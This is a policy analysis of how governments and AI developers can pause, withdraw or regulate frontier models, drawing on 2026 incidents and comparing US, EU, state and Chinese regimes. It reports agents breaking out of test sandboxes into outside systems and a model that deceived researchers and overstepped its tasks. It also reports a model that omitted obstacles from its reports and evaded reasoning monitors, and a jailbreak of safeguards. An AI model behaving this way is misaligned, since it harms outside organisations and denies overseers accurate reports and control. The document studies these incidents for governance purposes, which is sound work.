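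In OpenAI's later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This suggests that testing can be more dangerous than public use in this respect. Developers still have good reason to test without the usual safeguards, because they need to know what a model could do if someone removed them. Testing without close monitoring is much harder to justify. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had no such monitoring on these tests.

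The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the company had missed the warnings. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important without telling readers. They stood by their conclusions but admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An outside check that depends on an invitation is therefore a weak substitute for a regulator's right to enter a site.

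Other developers besides OpenAI had this problem. At the end of July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Because that list includes both serious break-ins and ordinary cheating, it can't show how often tests harm outsiders. By late October, though, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

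More capable models may make such incidents more likely unless developers train them differently. OpenAI described a new model that could work on a problem for a long time. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

### Holding back a trained model

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, which showed that a developer can stop even very expensive work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's largest planned run was still on hold while smaller ones continued, and that the new security measures had been costly and had delayed research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

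OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's safety policy required stronger safeguards, so the company slowed Astra's development. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

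The delay was short, and OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level. It judged the new safeguards good enough and released the model that month.

Later in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models, then resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time it kept the models offline. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found further ways to escape, which the company says it fixed. The August repairs had evidently not been enough, although OpenAI said it had contained the September incident.

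OpenAI also held back a finished model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model fell short in staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

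OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released a successor on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing gives an idea of what OpenAI might have lost by waiting longer, though it doesn't prove that competition hurried the release.

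The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as the original Astra on most tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first fault resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be much better than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it with the original Astra instead.

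OpenAI itself decided what to stop, what evidence it needed before restarting, and whether that evidence was good enough. This has some merit, because the company knows its own systems far better than an outsider does and can stop a training run in minutes. But it also bears the cost of each day's delay and earns money from an early release, while others may suffer much of the harm. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its safeguards for released models, but the reviewers had not verified this.

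### Who comes to depend on a model?

A developer that uses its model internally becomes the first to depend on it. According to OpenAI's safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's policy defines that threshold as roughly the point where a model is as useful to each of its researchers as a good mid-career research engineer. Withdrawing such a model would slow the company's research, including its safety research.

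Switching off all of a company's models might also make it harder to find out what had gone wrong. The July attack produced so much material that Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, even though these were often unreliable. OpenAI used agents to test its defences during the September pause, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. A regulator that ordered the company to switch off every model could therefore stop the people trying to fix the problem. It would be better to let some older models keep running under strict limits.

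Switching off a model does not undo the work it has done. A developer that learns a model was careless or deceptive may have to recheck software the model wrote months earlier, perhaps including parts of the monitoring system. Commonwealth Edison dealt with a similar problem at Byron by having qualified people repeat a sample of the checks. A software company could do the same, but only if it has kept records of which model did what and has a person or system it trusts to do the checking.

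Limited access to a new model lets a developer learn from real use while keeping the number of customers small. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and planned to admit more users working on cyber defence. This resembles the partial release of a modified crop. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regarded sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. A company in that position may be counting on the income from wider access before the testers have finished.

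A hosted model can gain millions of users within days of public release, but the developer can still tighten its safeguards, block individual customers or withdraw it. OpenAI, for example, adjusted how readily GPT-6.2 refused dangerous requests after finding that it was easier to trick. No such safeguard is perfect. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one attempt in 12, and an attacker can try many times.

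Low prices encourage businesses to build a model into routine work. In late October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also reaches the critical level for hacking, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI suggested using it to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). If OpenAI had to withdraw Terra, a firm using it for this task could probably switch to another model after some tests, but switching would be much harder for a firm that had dismissed its bookkeepers and built dozens of systems around Terra.

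An AI model is harder to withdraw when no safer model is available to replace it. Growers of genetically modified sugar beet could not easily go back to ordinary beet because there was too little seed. A developer can keep an older model running much more easily than a seed company can rebuild its stock, although this requires chips. If the developer retires the old model as soon as it launches the new one, withdrawing the new one will leave customers with a competitor's product or nothing at all.

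Substitutes don't help users who are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many people liked GPT-4o's warm manner, and some thought of it as a friend or partner. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

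OpenAI was entitled to withdraw GPT-4o and could do so with a few changes to its own software, yet it reversed the withdrawal almost immediately. No regulator was involved, and the decision was about a product rather than an urgent danger, so OpenAI might well have kept the model offline if it had been helping people make weapons. The second attempt was easier because most users had stopped using the model. A developer that expects to withdraw a model could make the withdrawal easier by first closing the model to new customers.

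### Copies nobody can recall

Open weights let researchers study a model, small companies adapt it, and customers avoid depending on a developer that might raise its prices or shut down. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it from those who misuse it. Users can also train out the safeguards that were trained into the model. CFG cites research in which this cost as little as $200.

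A leak makes a model about as hard to withdraw as a deliberate release of its weights does. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of a model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, which made the model a little harder to find but could not retrieve it from people who already had it. The largest models are somewhat easier to contain because they need expensive chips to run. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model, but they would first have to recognise it, and someone with a copy might have their own chips.

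Other developers can also reproduce a model's capabilities without its weights. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it. Other groups soon began to reproduce the method. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. OpenAI said it had strengthened its protection against this in GPT-6.2, but competitors can still learn from any model that answers the public's questions.

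Withholding a model therefore delays wider access to its abilities until open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It compared when each kind reached the same score on an index of many tests. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Astra, and either could be wrong for a particular skill, such as hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI expected open models to match the abilities of its July agents "soon".

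On those figures, keeping one model's weights private might delay an equally capable open model by three to eight months. The delay could be longer if test scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, or if the developer also keeps its model off the market, because competitors then can't learn from its answers. It could be shorter if another company is about to publish an equally capable model, so stopping one developer matters much less if its closest rivals carry on.

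If defenders get a powerful model even a few months before attackers have an equivalent, they can find and repair many dangerous software flaws first. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found such a flaw in Brotli, a program that compresses data for much of the web. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them. A head start helps only if the people who run the affected software install the repairs in time. A few months would also do little against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as a new biological weapon.

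### How far the comparison with a reactor holds

AI developers, like reactor builders, spend most of the money before the most informative tests. Both models and reactors can be started gradually, but they can still cause harm early on. Fermi 1's fuel melted while the reactor was well below full power, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the model behind them had any outside customers.

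A reactor becomes radioactive only once operators load the fuel and start the chain reaction, so the regulator knows when to require the final checks. A model acquires dangerous skills gradually during training, and its developer may not notice them until after running the right test. The results may also be misleading, because a reactor pump works the same way whether or not it is being inspected, but a model that recognises an evaluation might behave well only during it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than the original Astra did.

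Developers also replace AI models much sooner than utilities replace reactors. Vogtle 3 began commercial operation more than ten years after it was licensed, and customers will rely on it for decades. OpenAI released two versions of Astra within about 11 weeks. Refusing a single model therefore wastes less investment than refusing a reactor and leaves fewer people without a service they rely on. But a regulator that took 18 months to decide, the NRC staff's current target for reactors, would be ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced several times.

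Reactors and AI models differ most in what happens after shutdown. The Shoreham reactor took years to dismantle, even though it never got beyond low power. A developer can shut down a hosted model in minutes and have nothing to clean up, unless the model has already done damage elsewhere. A hosted model is therefore easier to withdraw than almost any reactor, until someone else has the weights.

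## What can governments do about an AI model already trained or released?

A developer can usually shut down a hosted model in minutes, so a government that wants one withdrawn rarely lacks the technical means. It does need the legal power to order the withdrawal and the will to keep the order in force. The United States gave such an order in June 2026 under an export law. EU and Chinese laws let officials take a model off the market, while American states mostly ask developers for plans and reports.

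### A review that companies may decline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners first, so they could strengthen their defences against hacking before others got it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a way for the government to examine such models before release.

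Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines, and it states that this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for a new model.

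So the order gives officials time to review a model but no power to refuse it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers did not take part, if officials set the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

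Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These rules seem meant to prevent theft of the models.

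The framework leaves out open models, although review before release would matter most for them because nobody can recall published weights. Officials may have reasoned that reviewing American open models would achieve little while Chinese developers publish similar ones.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This timing lets officials test the safeguards customers will get, but it does nothing about harm during training or internal use, such as the July attack on Hugging Face.

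### How Fable 5 went off sale and came back

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group working on cyber defence could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

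At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

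The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the need for the order. According to the government's version, given by former White House AI czar David Sacks and described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic had refused, and the order was a last resort. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow trick that revealed minor flaws.

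Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much older, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. It ran the tests itself, but they are specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to repeat. If the results are right, the order removed a model for doing something that competitors' customers could also do. Officials could still have been right to worry, because a trick that gets past one safeguard may be a sign that worse ones exist, and on 12 June nobody knew the extent of this one.

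The Commerce Department eased its controls on the models in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune (2026)). The exemption covered a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

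Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that, in return, the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also said it would work towards a shared standard for the industry.

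Lutnick's letter of 30 June mentioned an agreement to detect and address security risks, as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. But the letter ended the licence requirement completely, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's promises therefore don't appear to be conditions of a licence that Commerce could revoke. If the company broke a promise, Commerce would probably have to issue a new letter.

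### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

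Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two provisions the letter relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

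Both have the same weakness: they concern exports, and a customer who types a question into Fable gets an answer but never receives the model. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without getting its code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. The regulation on military intelligence is also a poor basis for a ban on every foreigner, including people such as a Canadian accountant or one of Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

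Commerce could reply that distillation may eventually let a foreign competitor extract much of the technology from Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained, because under the department's own rules a theoretical chance of obtaining technology doesn't count as releasing it. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which could draw on the letter, calls that authority novel and uncertain, and this seems the better view.

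An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A court might have settled that question, but the department lifted the controls a week later, leaving little time for a judge to rule while they were still in force.

The government had the means, one of the three parts of recourse, but partly by luck. Its order about foreigners in effect applied to everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. A developer that checks its users' passports could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans.

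The government was also willing to act, and acting early caused fairly little disruption, far less than the same order would have caused six months after release. Fable had been on sale for three days, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Greenberg Traurig warned of possible interruptions for companies whose software automatically switched to the newest model, but few could have rebuilt their work around Fable by then. Even so, Rozenshtein noted that the government had its own reason to finish quickly, since a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry.

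### The charge of licensing without a statute

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had planned a general launch, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names OpenAI shared with officials. OpenAI released the model more widely after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" on 8 July.

Officials also began to influence who could use the most powerful models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House said participation was voluntary.

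The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. Officials set the standard, choose the early users and decide when the public may have the model. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model but objects to doing so in secret, which could let a president delay a company he dislikes, or give his own party early access before an election and deny it to the other. Adam Conner wrote both this analysis and the October article in Lawfare, so the two are not independent.

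The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that rarely agrees with the Center for American Progress, makes much the same complaint. It says that officials can remove a model without a specific statute, published reasons or any threshold to meet, and that a company has nowhere to appeal. The last point goes too far, since even a customer was able to file a lawsuit within 11 days. But a company may prefer not to sue if it expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model.

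The administration responds in part that no licensing system exists. The executive order explicitly rules one out, and companies join the review voluntarily. Sacks presented the order on Fable as a response to one company's refusal to deal with a specific danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global (2026)).

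The first part of this answer is harder to accept because Lutnick wrote, when he announced Fable's return, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as CyberScoop reported. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

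The critics seem right about the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, since neither could sensibly have treated a government request as optional after 12 June. "Licensing" may still be too strong a word for a system with no settled procedure for refusing a model. It is closer to an informal veto that officials can use when they feel strongly enough, and that a court might take away.

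An informal veto also does less for safety than a published rule of equal strictness. Unlike the company in the plant example, a developer that doesn't know the standard can't foresee which safeguards it will have to add later. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules for encryption have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while officials have kept their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish the level of ability that triggers a review without publishing the test.

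### What six companies promised in September

On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, and to give an internal team the authority to implement them. Each company chooses an outside auditor to check the controls and the team, and an independent committee of its board oversees the work.

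These promises may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a company that publicly promises controls and doesn't build them. A different article from the Cato Institute supports this combination of flexible promises and possible enforcement. It also lists questions the accord leaves open, including who decides whether controls are strong enough, what the penalty is, and what happens when a new developer that never signed develops a frontier model.

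The accord could improve safety inside the six companies, because an auditor may notice a fault like the missing monitoring on OpenAI's tests. But it gives the government no new power to stop a model. The FTC would have to show that a company had broken a promise, probably long after the model was released, and a company that kept every promise could still release a dangerous model.

Companies also don't have to tell the federal government promptly when something goes wrong. Congress has not passed a law on how to report AI incidents, and the final version of the August framework has no process for public reports, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Officials who learn of an incident from the news have the same problem the FTC had with mergers in the 1960s.

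### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act has a much clearer trigger. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about a month (10²⁵ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds). The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Since developers plan training runs in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before it is finished.

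The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious damage across the EU. The developer has to run its own tests, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to regulators. It also has to send its notice, but it can release the model without waiting for anyone's approval.

The Commission's stronger powers come afterwards. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, either to check whether the developer is obeying the rules when its documents don't show this, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

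Before using Article 93, the Commission may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. The American government lacked this power in June. Anthropic made its promises to that government in a blog post, but the Commission could have made them binding and fined the company for breaking them.

The fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million for ignoring an order or refusing access to its model. Unlike the fines over Derrybrien, these fall on the company that can end the breach.

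The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No order to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model appears to have become public in the first four months, which is too short a time to tell whether the Commission would use its strongest power. Officials would first need to evaluate the model and justify their concern, and by then its developer may have replaced it.

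The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could therefore have to notify the Commission about a large model but still be largely free to use it in its own laboratory. Article 93 probably does not apply to a model that the developer never sells.

### American states ask for reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

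Such a developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of those risks. If a critical safety incident follows, it must tell the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, which few other laws require.

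The law doesn't let anyone in California stop a release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer breaks a rule, such as by failing to publish its report or follow its own plan. A developer that openly describes a serious risk and releases the model anyway may have complied with the law. The law also defines an incident narrowly, and Axios found that the state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face.

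New York came closer to a prohibition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign it only with amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

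The ban would have been hard to enforce because New York would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable, perhaps against a company with far better evidence about its own model. But it would have given the state a reason to go to court before anyone was hurt, which disclosure alone doesn't do. Even the disclosure laws may not last, because a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury.

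### Registration before launch in China

In China, a company needs the government's consent before it launches most chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, any generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The registration is formally called a "filing", but in practice officials review the service and can withhold registration. By the end of 2024, they had registered 302 services.

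The company tests its own service before it applies. Under technical standards, it checks its training data and puts a large bank of questions to the model, including some the model should refuse to answer. Much of this concerns forbidden political content, such as discussion of Tiananmen Square, although the standards also cover discrimination, privacy and other harms. A model could pass these tests and still be very good at breaking into computers.

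After launch, officials can still inspect a service, order corrections, and suspend it if the company refuses or the breach is serious. A company that finds illegal content has to stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. The state uses these powers often. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported action against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products, some of them unregistered.

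The Chinese system is therefore strong on all three parts of recourse for domestic services, but much weaker elsewhere. Its rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company's internal research or a model that only foreigners use. Regulators also can't retrieve published weights, such as those of DeepSeek's R1.

### Chips that leave with conditions attached

A government that can't withdraw a model may still be able to limit access to the chips that run it. This matters most for large open models, which need expensive equipment. American export licences for advanced chips set conditions on who may use the chips and for what, and the seller has to accept these conditions before delivery.

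In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding case by case whether to allow sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The company may not sell more than half as many there as it sells in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they are exported. The buyer must also have procedures to keep unauthorised people from using them, including over the internet. Commerce can verify the first two conditions while the chips are still in the United States, but the third applies after they have been exported.

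American officials can check on exported chips by visiting the buyer and asking to see them. In China they can do so only if the Chinese government cooperates. Under a Commerce Department policy in place since October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a visit for 60 days, the department can put the buyer on a list that makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days it can move the buyer to a stricter list. This gives the buyer a reason to press its government to allow the visit.

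But the sanction affects only future shipments. Chips already in a data centre can keep working for years, and an official who finds them missing won't know where they went. Commerce can fine or prosecute a seller that broke the rules, which may deter others, but it has no practical way to get the chips back from a buyer in China.

Several members of Congress want chips to report their location, and a bill called the Chip Security Act would require this for exports. In one design, a trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (half of 10 × 300, because the signal travels both ways). A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make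 it look nearer unless someone has extracted the key.

This would detect a chip that Commerce licensed for Malaysia but that is now responding from northern China. Locating a chip precisely would require many trusted computers. A chip with no internet connection wouldn't respond, but a licence could treat failure to respond as a breach. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, a gap the Remote Access Security Act is meant to close.

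### Where recourse is missing

| Regime | Trigger | Stage of the model's life | Strongest power | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review framework | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before limited release | None if the developer declines | Unclear, because the process is secret |
| US export controls | A letter from the Commerce Department | Any stage at which foreigners have access | A licence requirement, effective at once | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days |
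| White House accord | A company's signature | Development and use | Perhaps an FTC case over a broken promise | No known case over a broken promise |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Notice during training; enforcement mainly after release | Withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of turnover | No known withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Mostly at and after release | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No release stopped, since the law doesn't allow it |
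| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mostly at and after release | Fines | Not yet in force |
| Chinese registration | A public service that could influence opinion | Before public launch, then continuously | Refusal or suspension | Frequent |
| US chip licences | Export of an advanced chip | Before anyone trains or runs a model on it | Refusal of further chips | Frequent for sales to China |

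Governments lack clear legal power over a model that its developer uses only internally. OpenAI could have stopped its July agents, but no American statute clearly allowed an official to order it to do so. The EU and Chinese rules mainly cover products for the public. Commerce might have restricted access to the model by OpenAI's foreign employees. Its legal case would be stronger there than it was for Fable's customers, because staff who handle the weights do receive the technology. But such a restriction might not stop an unsafe test, since the American employees could continue it.

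Governments' positions differ more once a hosted model is on sale. The European Commission has the power and the means to withdraw a popular model, but it might be unwilling to, because European companies would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere kept. The US government showed in June that it was willing to act, but a judge might well decide that it lacked the power. A developer facing such action can comply, as Anthropic did, or go to court and hope to keep selling the model in the meantime.

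Better law can help with open-weight models only before the weights are published. After that, the Commission could order a developer to take its model off a download site, and a Chinese official could shut down the developer's own chatbot, but either action would affect only one copy among thousands. Chip controls might keep some users from running the largest models, but they do little about a smaller model that runs on equipment people already own.

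## How would staged approval of a frontier AI model work?

An American AI developer can train a model and have its own staff use it without government permission. Under staged approval, it would need permission for each of these steps and for release. One of the most detailed plans, *Certified Safe*, would license frontier models much as the United States certifies aircraft. It proposes a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, which would have to give its approval before a developer moved from one phase of a project to the next.

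### From the training plan to the deployment card

The developer would first report how much computing it planned to use. If the plan exceeded 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later chose, the developer would need the agency's authorisation before it began training.

The developer's application would describe the model's design and data and show that the data centre could protect the model from theft. It would also predict the model's test scores at several checkpoints during training, with a range around each prediction. Developers can do this because performance tends to improve fairly regularly with more computing power and data, a pattern they call a scaling law. A board of officials and independent experts would check the reasoning. Developers would have some reason to forecast accurately, because they would have to pay for unnecessary security if they forecast too high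 and might have the training run stopped if they forecast too low.

At each checkpoint, the developer would save a copy of the model and test it. If the scores fell outside the predicted range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. It would have to strengthen its security if the model was becoming much more capable than expected. The board could halt training in extreme cases, such as when a model matched the best in the world only a third of the way through.

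Meanwhile, the two sides would write a list of requirements for the finished model and a plan for testing each one. Aircraft builders similarly plan their tests while the prototype is being built. Some requirements can't be written earlier because they depend on which abilities the model develops. For example, if checkpoint tests suggested that the finished model would be able to use websites without help, the agency might require it to obey the instructions that sites publish for automated visitors.

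If the agency waits until training is under way to agree on a requirement, the developer will already have spent much of its computing budget and will resist any demand that would mean starting again. As with nuclear hold points, the agency would do better to settle, before training begins, the requirements that are hardest to meet in a finished model.

After training, the developer would run the tests and explain how the results met each requirement. The agency would have full access to the model, so it could repeat a secret sample of the tests and add its own. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could offer more evidence, retrain the model, or ask for approval for a more limited use. Retraining would mean repeating many tests, so developers would often prefer the limited use.

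A developer that won approval would receive a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. The developer would then have to retest the model as new tools appeared, report harmful incidents and admit inspectors. The agency could suspend or revoke the certificate.

### What aircraft certification can't supply

Aircraft rules are often precise enough for a test pilot to check. For instance, once a two-engined airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. When a design has unusual features, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds special conditions; the Airbus A380 had 32. Rules for an AI model, such as a ban on helping anyone build a weapon, would be much harder to write this precisely, and it would be harder still to show that they covered every serious danger. *Certified Safe* classes both writing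 requirements and testing them as "deep" problems, meaning that approval can't work without much more research.

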